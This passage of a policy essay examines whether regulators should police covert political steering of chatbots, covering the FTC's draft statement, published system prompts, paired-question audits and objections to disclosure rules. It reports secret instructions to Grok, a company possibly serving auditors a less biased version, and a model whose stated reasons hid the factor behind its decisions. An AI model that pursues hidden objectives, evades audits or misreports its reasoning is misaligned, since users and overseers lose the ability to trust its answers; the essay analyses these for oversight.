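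The remedy differs too, because the FTC wants to correct what users believe the product is doing rather than have the sponsor named. If a lobby paid a company to make its chatbot favour lower taxes, the company might satisfy the FTC's draft by clearly disclosing that aim, without naming the lobby. A company could also avoid the problem by promising less, since openly selling a chatbot as a conservative or progressive adviser misleads nobody about its politics.

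The FTC also has limited power over campaigners, because its authority generally covers businesses, not genuine nonprofits. A chatbot that a party or advocacy group built and gave away would probably fall outside it, though election law already covers some of those chatbots. The two approaches therefore complement each other, since the FTC is better placed to deal with technology companies and election regulators are better placed to deal with campaigns.

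### Whether the marketing makes a promise

The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about what a product could do. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", so the FTC could ask whether the chatbot did a lawyer's work. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the draft policy statement shifts the focus from a product's abilities to its hidden objectives, and that companies have said much less about those objectives.

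Sayyed argues that many of the slogans the FTC quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket," are puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that reasonable people don't take literally. The FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the text. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as surveys or tests of the advertisement, that reasonable consumers think the advertisement makes that claim. Sayyed objects that the FTC has instead combined different companies' slogans into one promise for the whole industry.

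ICLE adds that the companies warn people about mistakes. OpenAI has written that "[a]ccuracy will never reach 100%", and Grok's terms tell users not to rely on its answers as truth. The FTC has a good reply, which is that a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that the company has deliberately instructed the chatbot to favour one side. Similarly, a financial adviser who admits to occasional arithmetic errors has not disclosed a commission on the fund she recommends. The FTC also acknowledges in the draft that AI systems only "strive for" complete accuracy. Its theory therefore requires only a promise to try to be accurate, which is much easier to find in the marketing than a promise to be accurate.

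The puffery objection is harder to answer, because "thinking partner" promises almost nothing. The FTC would have a better case if it took companies one at a time and relied on each one's specific claims. If Anthropic, for example, had secretly told Claude to favour a party, its public commitment to political even-handedness would be far more useful to the FTC than a slogan. ACT, a trade association for app developers, supports enforcement when a company promises to pursue one objective but knowingly sells something materially different. ICLE also accepts that the FTC may investigate whether companies honour their "concrete representations".

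### What users expect

The draft's main evidence about users comes from a Forbes column on Anthropic research, which found that over 90 percent of the time, people accept chatbot answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think companies train chatbots to do. Someone can trust a chatbot and still expect its maker to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that chatbots pursue several objectives at once, often as users expect, and admits in a footnote that the exact line for bias may be hard to draw.

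The evidence that companies are secretly distorting facts is even weaker. Sayyed traces it to a single Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the FTC "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". Sayyed suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies to learn what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens.

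The FTC could answer that the 1983 test sometimes lets it presume what consumers believe when a company has left something out. That presumption is easier to defend for partisan politics than for most of the draft's other examples. Some people may expect a chatbot to soften a statistic about race or gender, but few would expect a general-purpose chatbot to have secret instructions to help a candidate. A company might reply that Americans already perceive a political lean in most leading models, as the Stanford and Dartmouth study found. But someone who attributes a left lean to training data still doesn't know that the company put it there on purpose. Asking users directly what they expect would provide better evidence than either argument.

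Materiality raises a similar problem. The FTC normally presumes that a claim matters to buyers if the claim is express or concerns something central, such as a product's performance. For other implied claims, the 1983 policy calls for "special caution". The FTC can reasonably say that nothing is more central to a chatbot than whether it is trying to answer the question. Sayyed agrees that users may well care, but wants proof, especially when the steering affects only some answers on contested topics. Most conversations are not about politics, and a person who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets might not mind hidden bias in its answers about immigration.

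Some critics would leave the problem to competition, but users cannot punish a company for a slant that looks like an ordinary answer. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC is supposed to look closely before acting against products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its AI product in 2024 after the public objected to ideologically charged false outputs, but anyone could see what was wrong with those outputs. Sayyed himself accepts that a choice of chatbots is not enough if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

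### What accuracy means for a contested question

The draft's reliance on "accuracy" is a more basic weakness. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that accuracy works as a concept for a system that helps with medical diagnosis, because people can establish the right answer. A chatbot may also get individual facts right or wrong, but EFF calls accuracy "incoherent" as a measure of a language model's overall behaviour. Sayyed makes much the same point about marriage advice, persuasive essays and disputed historical judgements, which have many defensible answers. Political advice often does too. No official could establish, for example, which of California's 61 candidates for governor was the accurate recommendation for a particular voter.

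Critics also dispute the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. A developer who corrects a skew in the training data may make the answers more accurate, and an outsider who sees only that the answers changed cannot tell whether they became more or less accurate.

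The FTC's best reply is that it can compare what a company told the public with what the company instructed the chatbot to do, without deciding which answer is right. Sayyed recommends roughly this limit, restricting the theory to facts that investigators can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to or followed a stated constraint. The February 2025 Grok instruction would pass this test. The FTC could establish that Grok was instructed to ignore certain sources without deciding whether Musk or Trump had spread misinformation.

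Steering through post-training would be harder to prove, because the FTC would need internal evidence of the company's aim. If it tried to infer the aim from the answers alone, it would have to decide which political answers were slanted, and the free-speech objections would become much more serious. The draft does not rule out that approach. Arnold & Porter warn that "[a]ny perceived bias" could lead to an FTC inquiry.

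### Whether the rule applies to every ideology

According to Sayyed, the draft's examples all point in one political direction. They concern "equity", "historical injustices", the avoidance of unequal effects on different groups, and "left-wing ideology". A footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce speech unprotected by the First Amendment, without applying the deception test to them. Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety rule can also prevent users from getting what they asked for. He would apply the same test to every hidden objective, whatever its content. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations joined, asks the FTC to withdraw the draft.

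The FTC can point out that its principle applies to any undisclosed objective, whatever the motive, so a secret instruction to favour conservatives would be as deceptive as one to favour progressives. It can also defend the exemption for refusals, because a user who gets a refusal usually knows that the chatbot hasn't done what they asked. That defence doesn't cover a safety rule that changes an answer without telling the user.

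Officials could still enforce a neutrally worded principle selectively, so opponents fear they would pursue only their political enemies. The FTC's choice of examples makes that fear more reasonable. By July 2026, the instruction protecting Musk and Trump had been public for well over a year, and xAI had confirmed it. The FTC could have cited it as an example of hidden steering and shown that it would apply the principle to the president's allies. Instead, it relied mostly on hypothetical conduct by the other side.

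### Colorado's law and the status of the draft

The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, revised in May 2026 and effective in January 2027. In the FTC's reading, the law could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a system. The FTC argues that a company might quietly alter accurate answers to avoid liability, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires a company to deceive people.

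Sayyed and ICLE reply that a company can obey both laws by changing its system to comply with Colorado's rules and telling users it has done so, which is the solution the FTC itself offers. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might respond that the state law makes hidden distortion more likely, because companies would struggle to disclose every change. That response seems weak, since the state law could make deception tempting without requiring it. The FTC could drop the argument about state law without damaging its case against covert political steering.

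The FTC does not appear to have finalised or revised the draft by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of a case based on it. Even a final version would not bind companies. Sayyed notes that courts would interpret Section 5 for themselves and that an industry-wide duty would require a formal rulemaking with hearings and a developed record of evidence. But Section 5 already applies to AI companies, so the FTC could sue one for covert steering without finalising the draft. It would then have to prove what that company had promised its users.

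## The case for publishing chatbot instructions and auditing answers

The FTC's draft would let a company avoid a deception charge by disclosing its ideological aims. Some of the draft's critics want companies to publish the text of their chatbots' instructions instead, which is more concrete than a statement of aims. In their view, a company shouldn't have to describe its own politics. Outsiders would test the chatbot's answers, and the public could judge whether the instructions or the answers were slanted.

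### Support from left and right

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) made this argument in the joint comment in which EFF also called accuracy "incoherent" as a measure of a chatbot. The three digital-rights groups, which criticize the Trump administration's AI policy, object to making a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, since the company may sincerely disagree. But a system prompt already exists, so the company can publish it without writing anything new or taking a position on whether the instruction is biased. In February 2025, a publication rule would have required xAI to publish the line about ignoring sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, but not to call it partisan.

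The groups call mandatory prompt disclosure only a "possibly valid" approach, because courts might treat it as unlawful compelled speech. They are more cautious about requiring companies to publish test scores, since researchers have found that many AI benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. For now, they would use such tests mainly to check claims companies already make in their advertising.

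As evidence of public support, the three groups cite *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89 percent of participants favoured some level of system prompt transparency. "Some level" could mean anything from a short summary to the full text, so the figure is better evidence of support for transparency in general than for any particular law.

On the right, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, proposes a broader duty in *AI Transparency*. It wants Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" that sets out the values a company intends its model to have, its policies on different kinds of content, and any post-training changes that shape the answers. The institute doesn't want the government to choose a model's politics, but it argues that Americans "deserve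 to know where the dial is set".

The institute believes that executives deliberately bias their models to the left, but its evidence of intent is weak. In April 2025 the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI should bias ChatGPT towards "better policies", and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it", which reads like a joke. The institute has a better example in Meta's 200-page internal rules for chatbots, which a whistleblower leaked to Reuters in August 2025. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. The case shows that companies write detailed rules the public never sees, and that exposure can lead companies to change them, though it had nothing to do with party politics.

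Requiring a company to state its intended values could cover steering through post-training, which publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal. But the company would probably describe its values flatteringly, whereas the prompt is the text the model receives.

### The federal purchasing rules

The Trump administration has already tried a version of this idea for the AI that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) instructs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is that models should answer factual questions truthfully. The second is that developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

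This definition resembles that of covert political steering because it depends on both intent and concealment. If a vendor has told the model to favour tax cuts in every answer, the exception applies only if users can easily find out about the instruction.

The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Under a literal reading, a vendor could comply by publishing an openly slanted prompt. That would be risky, though, because the same principle calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and the order attacks diversity, equity and inclusion by name.

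OMB made prompt disclosure optional. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) instructs agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also request system prompts, the results of political-bias tests and details of any changes a reseller has made, but only if they decide they need more information. The vendor gives all this to the agency, not the public. It isn't clear how a slant disclosed to a procurement office would become "readily accessible" to the employee using the chatbot. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

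In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, then drafted a standard clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft kept the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users had prompted or could see, so publishing a slanted prompt would not have protected a vendor. It also allowed the government to test models with its own questions and keep those questions secret. Secrecy stops companies from training their models to pass, but it also makes a failing grade hard to contest.

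GSA dropped the ban from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

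Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the "unbiased AI principles" from GSA's AI contract clause. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was. The clause no longer lists the principles, but agencies can still request documents about compliance with them. The wording may change again because a formal rulemaking will follow, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

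The federal experiment offers little evidence about public disclosure. Over fifteen months, the government moved from letting vendors comply by disclosing their instructions to relying mostly on its own tests, and it never required vendors to show ordinary users a system prompt.

### What companies publish now

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the South Africa episode of May 2025. By that November, according to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), its public repository included the prompts for Grok 4 on X and on Grok's own website, for the account that replies to users on X, and for the feature that explains posts. It also had the text that xAI adds when other businesses use its models. Google and Meta published no prompts for their leading systems. In an earlier comparison, from July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found none from OpenAI either. xAI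 still had its repository online in 2026.

Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps the old versions available. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, runs an automated daily check for changes. His post *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, on its release, with the previous one. It describes a long new section on copyright, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. The same comparison would reveal a new instruction about a political party, but only if Anthropic included it in the published text.

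The published Claude Opus 5 prompt, in an excerpt that Willison reproduced, includes instructions for discussing American export controls on Anthropic's own models, a political dispute in which the company has a stake. Under these instructions, Claude should give "a fair, accurate account", keep personal opinions out of it and refer people to a linked statement for more. Because the text is public, readers can judge whether that referral favours the company.

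In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He overlooked xAI, which also publishes prompts, but his remark suggests that the practice was still not normal at other labs.

Some companies also publish general principles for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude. These documents include some of a company's training goals, which a system prompt may leave out. The America First Policy Institute argues that even these documents aren't detailed enough for outsiders to check whether a model does what its developer intended.

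### What a published prompt can miss

The published prompt may not be the one in use. In July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI blamed a system prompt that told the chatbot it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. A legal duty to publish prompts would probably need something similar, along with an inspector who could compare the published prompt with the live one.

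Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete too. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, the answer included rules for using the tool. According to that answer, Anthropic adds separate blocks of instructions when certain features, such as web search, are on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one contained details missing from the published text. A slanted search instruction could therefore stay hidden. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts also don't apply to products that other businesses build on Claude. Those businesses can write their own instructions and keep them private.

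Even a complete and current prompt may be a poor guide to what a chatbot will do. Someone who read that Grok was unafraid to offend the politically correct might have expected rude jokes, but probably not antisemitism. The three groups acknowledge this problem and cite a second paper by Neumann and colleagues, *Prompt Governance?*, which describes research on system prompts as making "divergent and sometimes contradictory claims" about what such instructions can achieve.

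Post-training would be the largest gap in a law that covered only prompts. A company that has trained its model to favour one party can publish its real prompt without revealing the bias. Outsiders can't check for it by comparing the model with a neutral original, because there isn't one. As the three groups explain, a model fresh from its initial training isn't much use as a chatbot, and every method of making it useful involves somebody's choices about which answers are better. Such a law would also give a company that wanted to hide its steering a good reason to move it into training.

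A partial remedy would be to publish the written guidelines that companies give the people or models that score answers during training. These guidelines already exist, as system prompts do, so a company would not have to describe its beliefs. Companies would probably object that the guidelines are trade secrets. Publishing them would also not reveal any slant that came from the scorers' own preferences.

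### How an outside audit works

An audit tests the chatbot's answers, so it can detect a political slant whichever part of the system introduced it. Auditors usually ask matched questions from opposite political sides and compare the chatbot's responses.

Suppose an auditor writes 500 pairs of requests. In one pair, the first request is for a speech supporting a ballot measure to raise income tax, and the second is for a speech opposing it. The wording is otherwise identical. The auditor sends each request in a new conversation and records "full help" if the chatbot writes the speech without refusing or adding a rebuttal. A week later, the auditor runs the whole test again. The results might look like this:

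| Outcome | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full help for both sides | 400 pairs | 400 pairs |
| Full help for neither side | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Full help for the left-wing request only | 36 pairs | 50 pairs |
| Full help for the right-wing request only | 34 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Left-wing requests that got full help | 87.2% | 90% |
| Right-wing requests that got full help | 86.8% | 84% |

The gap between the two sides has grown from 0.4 to 6 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor ignores the 430 pairs in which both sides got the same treatment and looks at the other 70. An even-handed chatbot should split those roughly 35 to 35. McNemar's test, a standard calculation, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total. For week 2 that is 30² ÷ 70, or about 12.9, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84 for statistical significance.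 An even-handed chatbot would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tests.

The change from one week to the next is less conclusive. By a simple calculation, a change this large would happen by chance one or two times in a hundred, so an auditor comparing results every week could expect roughly one false alarm a year. Repeating the test would usually show whether the change was real.

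In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to seven models making simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one experiment they varied a sentence about the applicant's religion across 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its stated reasons included religion only 12.4 percent of the time. None of these tasks was political, but the results are relevant to political audits because a user would not notice a gap that small, and an auditor can't rely on a chatbot's stated reasoning to explain one.

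Choosing the questions is harder than doing the statistics. Matched requests work well for candidates and ballot measures, where a fair chatbot should help both sides equally, but badly when the evidence strongly favours one side. A chatbot that adds a correction to a speech claiming that vaccines cause autism, but not to a speech denying it, would fail a crude symmetry test. The person or AI scoring the answers may also have a political lean.

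The auditor should test the public version of the chatbot through ordinary accounts, with web search switched on. Otherwise a company could recognise the auditor and supply a less biased version, or the test could miss political bias in the search results.

### What political-bias tests have found

Anthropic has published an automated test of political even-handedness, with prompts covering hundreds of political stances. By Anthropic's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic wrote the test and made one of the models that did well on it, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. Because the test is public, competitors and researchers can try to confirm the ranking, but any company could also train a model to do well on its questions. The result is already dated, because Anthropic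 had released Fable 5.1 by September 2026 and a score for one model doesn't carry over to its successor.

Independent researchers have used several other methods, with different results. The Stanford and Dartmouth study of May 2025 measured perceived slant by having Americans judge the answers. The America First Policy Institute cites research in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 political questionnaires. The other model's developers had deliberately trained it to lean right.

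Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models on the same scales as politicians, judges and voters. They avoid the word "bias" because political scientists have no agreed neutral point from which to measure it. The models voted on 1,221 bills that Congress had considered, ruled on Supreme Court cases and answered 46 questions from a national election survey. Most came out as moderate overall, but strong positions on individual topics cancelled out in the averages. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

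This is a serious problem for any audit that reports a single score. A company could tilt its chatbot on one ballot measure without noticeably moving the average, so auditors would need to report results by topic, with enough questions on each. The study is also a limited model for auditing. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a voter, a judge or a member of Congress, and someone asking for help with a ballot gets a different kind of answer. Results were broadly similar without the roles, but the models still had to choose from fixed options. The method measures the positions a model expresses, as Aldahoul and colleagues emphasise, and can't establish how the model came to express them.

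### What an audit can prove about intent

An audit can prove that a chatbot treated two sides differently, but not that anyone intended it to. The 50–20 split in the example could come from a secret instruction, a training change whose political effect nobody foresaw, or a shift in the web pages the chatbot was finding.

Auditors can narrow down the possible causes of a tilt. If it appeared overnight and the company had not released a new model, someone may have edited the prompt or the search settings. Auditors can also put the same questions to the model through the service that businesses rent, where the consumer app's prompt may not apply. If the tilt appears only in the app, it probably comes from the app's instructions or search system rather than the trained model. A mild lean across dozens of issues could easily come from training data, but a sudden tendency to defend one politician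 or the company's owner is harder to explain as an accident.

None of this shows who made the change or why. To find out, investigators need the company's internal records and possibly a witness. The America First Policy Institute proposes protecting employees who report that their company has broken its transparency commitments. Such protection could be especially useful when the steering is done through post-training, where outsiders have little to examine. The most practical arrangement would be to require companies to keep their prompt histories and scoring guidelines, and to let a regulator demand them when repeated audits find an unexplained political tilt.

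Under the 2025 executive order, a vendor selling to the federal government breaks the neutrality rule only if it slanted its model on purpose, which is hard to prove. GSA's final clause avoids that problem by letting the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" whether or not anyone intended it. This test is easier to enforce, but a vendor could lose business over an accidental slant, and officials must decide which answers count as ideological. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that it could become code for refusing to work with companies whose content the government disliked.

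## The case against a government disclosure rule

McSherry's worry about "unsolicited ideological content" is part of a broader case against regulating hidden steering at all. Its supporters think users, rival companies and reporters are safer judges of a chatbot's politics than officials are, though they don't defend secret bias. Most of them wrote in July 2026, when the FTC was taking comments on its draft. They agree that the agency should not police political slant, but disagree about whether the government should require any disclosure.

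### How far the opponents go

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the firmest opponent of a disclosure rule. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) defend the right of AI companies to "program their outputs however they see fit". They compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without warning buyers, and ask whether game designers would also have to declare their politics before releasing a game.

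TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, concedes in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. The FTC already takes that view of search engines that don't label paid results. TechFreedom doesn't say whether the same is true when a lobby pays for slanted answers about taxes. It might well say no, since it believes the FTC's authority stops at commercial speech.

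EFF and its two co-signers object mainly to the FTC's version. They suggest requiring companies to publish system prompts and "model cards", which are standard fact sheets about a model. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole draft, but "strongly supports a vigorous FTC" that pursues companies for deceiving customers about AI products. A legislator who cited all these groups as opponents of disclosure would misrepresent at least EFF and its co-signers.

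### Whether steering needs a neutral baseline

To accuse a company of steering its chatbot, a regulator seemingly has to know how the chatbot would have answered otherwise. Szóka and colleagues ask of "ideological" answers, "as compared to what?" EFF argues, from its account of post-training, that no "unaltered" model exists. Hiring politically balanced people to score the answers would not create one either. EFF quotes the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative cross-section of society would probably pass on the assumptions of its time. If all this is right, an official who calls a chatbot slanted is comparing its answers with the ones that official would have preferred.

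A newspaper's test shows how hard it is to identify a neutral chatbot. According to The New Republic, The Washington Post found in June 2026 that most chatbots' answers tilted left, while Google's Gemini gave both sides far more often than the others. Even giving both sides is a choice, and a poor one when nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

This argument is decisive against any rule that forbids slant or demands balance, but it is much weaker against a rule about deliberate instructions. Nobody needs a neutral chatbot for comparison to see that Grok's search instruction of February 2025 was deliberate. Fentonmiller objects that "what the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing." He may be right, but a disclosure rule concerns only whether the editing is secret.

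The baseline problem does come back when somebody has to decide which instructions are political. An instruction to treat all viewpoints even-handedly affects political answers, and so does one to follow the scientific consensus on climate change. If the law covered only "political" instructions, a company could leave out the ones it considered common sense. Publishing the entire prompt avoids this sorting, but post-training has no equivalent solution, because a model's politics may come from thousands of small scoring decisions that nobody thought of as political. For that kind of steering, the lack of a baseline remains a serious objection even to a carefully written rule.

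### Whether a regulator must judge political content

In 2004 the liberal group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined. Szóka and colleagues recount that he saw no way to assess the complaint without judging Fox's reporting. A company deceives customers when it doesn't deliver what it promised, and Muris reasoned that an official can decide whether a company has delivered political fairness only by judging the politics.

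Publishers promised political neutrality long before chatbots existed. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* told readers it was free of political prejudice of any kind, and few people would argue that the FTC should have checked its entries. Szóka says in a TechFreedom press release that the agency "can no more regulate the bias or objectivity of AI services" than that of encyclopedias or cable news. Purnell and Thierer expect the same problem even if the law only required companies to state their ideology honestly, because officials would have to compare each statement with the chatbot's code and answers to decide, for example, whether a self-described conservative chatbot was conservative enough.

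Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic worldview. It discloses its bias, as the FTC wants, but its slogan is that it "tells you the truth". Under the FTC's draft, the slogan might negate the disclosure, and the maker of a religious chatbot could then face a false-advertising charge because the chatbot gives religious answers.

The best reply is that some disclosure duties don't depend on whether the content is fair. If a campaign pays a company to change its chatbot's answers, an investigator needs to find the contract and establish that users saw no notice. The company would have broken the rule even if the answers were accurate. Similarly, an inspector checking a published prompt only has to see whether its text matches the live one. Truthly could easily meet both requirements.

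American broadcasters have been subject to both balance rules and disclosure rules. The fairness doctrine required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues, which meant that the FCC had to judge balance. The agency abandoned the doctrine in 1987, and President Reagan vetoed a bill to write it into law. Szóka and colleagues present this as a warning against regulating media in the name of fairness. But the disclosure rule, which requires stations to identify sponsors and involves no judgement about balance, is still in force.

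So the objection to judging content defeats a vague standard such as "accuracy" or "neutrality" but has little force against narrower duties. Officials would still need to decide whether a paid message was political, as broadcasting regulators already do. Because the narrower duties avoid harder judgements, they don't cover owners who steer a chatbot without being paid, or steering introduced in post-training.

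### Whether users and competitors can do the job

Even a well-drafted disclosure rule would not be worth its burdens if users could easily spot a slanted chatbot and leave. Szóka and colleagues believe they can, because people "aren't locked into any particular AI service" and can put the same question to several chatbots and compare the slant of the answers. Purnell and Thierer add that reporters and researchers publish bias tests, such as the Post's, much as professional reviewers warn players about a video game's politics. EFF, which is friendlier to regulation, also points out that companies compete by advertising different commitments.

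The Grok episodes give this some support. Users discovered both the February and the May 2025 instructions, and xAI withdrew them and began publishing its prompts, though no law required it to. A regulator would probably have taken months to act.

But users could catch those instructions because they were so crude. To catch subtler slanting, someone who wants advice on a judicial race would have to consult several chatbots, notice that they disagreed and work out which one was slanted. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that anyone gave a secret instruction, and agreement isn't much reassurance if, as the Post found, most chatbots lean the same way. Professional testers are more patient, but they are unlikely to cover every county's ballot measures. The comparison with video games also fails here because a reviewer plays the same game that everyone else buys, while a chatbot answers each user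 separately and its owner can change the instructions overnight.

The other premise is that a company loses customers when it is exposed, which may not always be true. The New Republic reports that xAI got the cheapest deal in the federal government's AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. The low price may explain the deal, but it still shows that a very public failure need not drive away a large customer. Some users would presumably also be pleased to learn that their chatbot favoured their politics.

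The argument from competition is weakest when steering is hidden, because users can't punish a company for something they never learn about. The argument works well against rules that would dictate a chatbot's answers, but it arguably supports a duty to publish facts, because competition works better when customers are better informed. EFF makes roughly this argument when it says that transparency can promote "a healthy marketplace founded on user and deployer choice".

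### Whether officials would use the rule against opponents

Politicians care what chatbots say about them, and the people who enforce consumer law are politicians or their appointees. Purnell and Thierer predict that future administrations would use the FTC's proposed power to make speech match their own views. EFF warns that a later commission could declare a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccine safety a "suppression of accuracy". Mike Masnick thinks the abuse has already begun. In Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), he repeats a former FTC lawyer's sarcastic request for a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which ideologies to support.

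Formal independence may not protect an agency much from political pressure. In 2020 Republican lawmakers demanded that the FTC act against "censorship" by technology platforms. Joe Simons, the FTC's Republican chairman, answered that the agency's authority did not extend to "political content curation". Szóka and colleagues cite a Politico report from that August that Trump's aides were interviewing possible replacements for Simons.

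The clearest case involving chatbots comes from Missouri, where Andrew Bailey, the state's Republican attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 after their chatbots answered a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. The Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* calls this "a straightforward historical question". It says ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last even though he moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. It doesn't say that Microsoft's Copilot did so, though Microsoft also received a letter.

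Bailey cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and suggested that the companies had falsely advertised their chatbots as neutral. He demanded to know whether they had trained their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and asked for all internal records on how they selected or censored inputs. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* says this request could cover nearly every document about training a language model. Bailey had not written to xAI, although its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

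Two legal scholars told Platformer that Bailey's position was weak. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that having the power to enforce consumer law doesn't entitle an attorney general to threaten enforcement to change how a chatbot ranks Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous" but said it might work anyway, because an official can use the documents to embarrass a company, which may prefer appeasement to a fight. "The formal rule doesn't matter", she said, if the political incentives favour giving in.

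Later cases are less clear. On 23 October 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving and harming Texans. Paxton was running for the US Senate, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that Elon Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT, was helping to fund his campaign. Texas had taken no action against Musk, even though Grok had been criticized for letting users make fake pornographic images of real people. This looks politically motivated, but the suit concerns suicides, shootings and children's safety, and Paxton had also gone after Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox.

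Democrats have pursued AI companies as well. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes opened an investigation of Grok over sexual images, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Neither case is about political answers, and no Democratic official appears to have made a demand like Bailey's. In the nearest equivalent, an older case unrelated to AI, a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, which sued and won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in 2024. Enforcement can also cross party lines. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, describes a subpoena that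 New York's Democratic attorney general served for a coalition too large to come from one party.

One strong example and several ambiguous ones make it reasonable to fear that officials would abuse a disclosure rule, though they don't establish that abuse would be routine. Unlike the objections about baselines and content, this one applies to every rule, because an official could enforce even a simple filing requirement only against companies that gave unwelcome answers. The risk is much greater under a vague rule, such as one requiring "accuracy", because a company can't be sure it has complied, and its easiest defence may be to make the chatbot more flattering to whoever is in office. If the law instead requires a company to publish its prompt and name anyone who paid to change it, a company that has done both can ask a court to dismiss the case.

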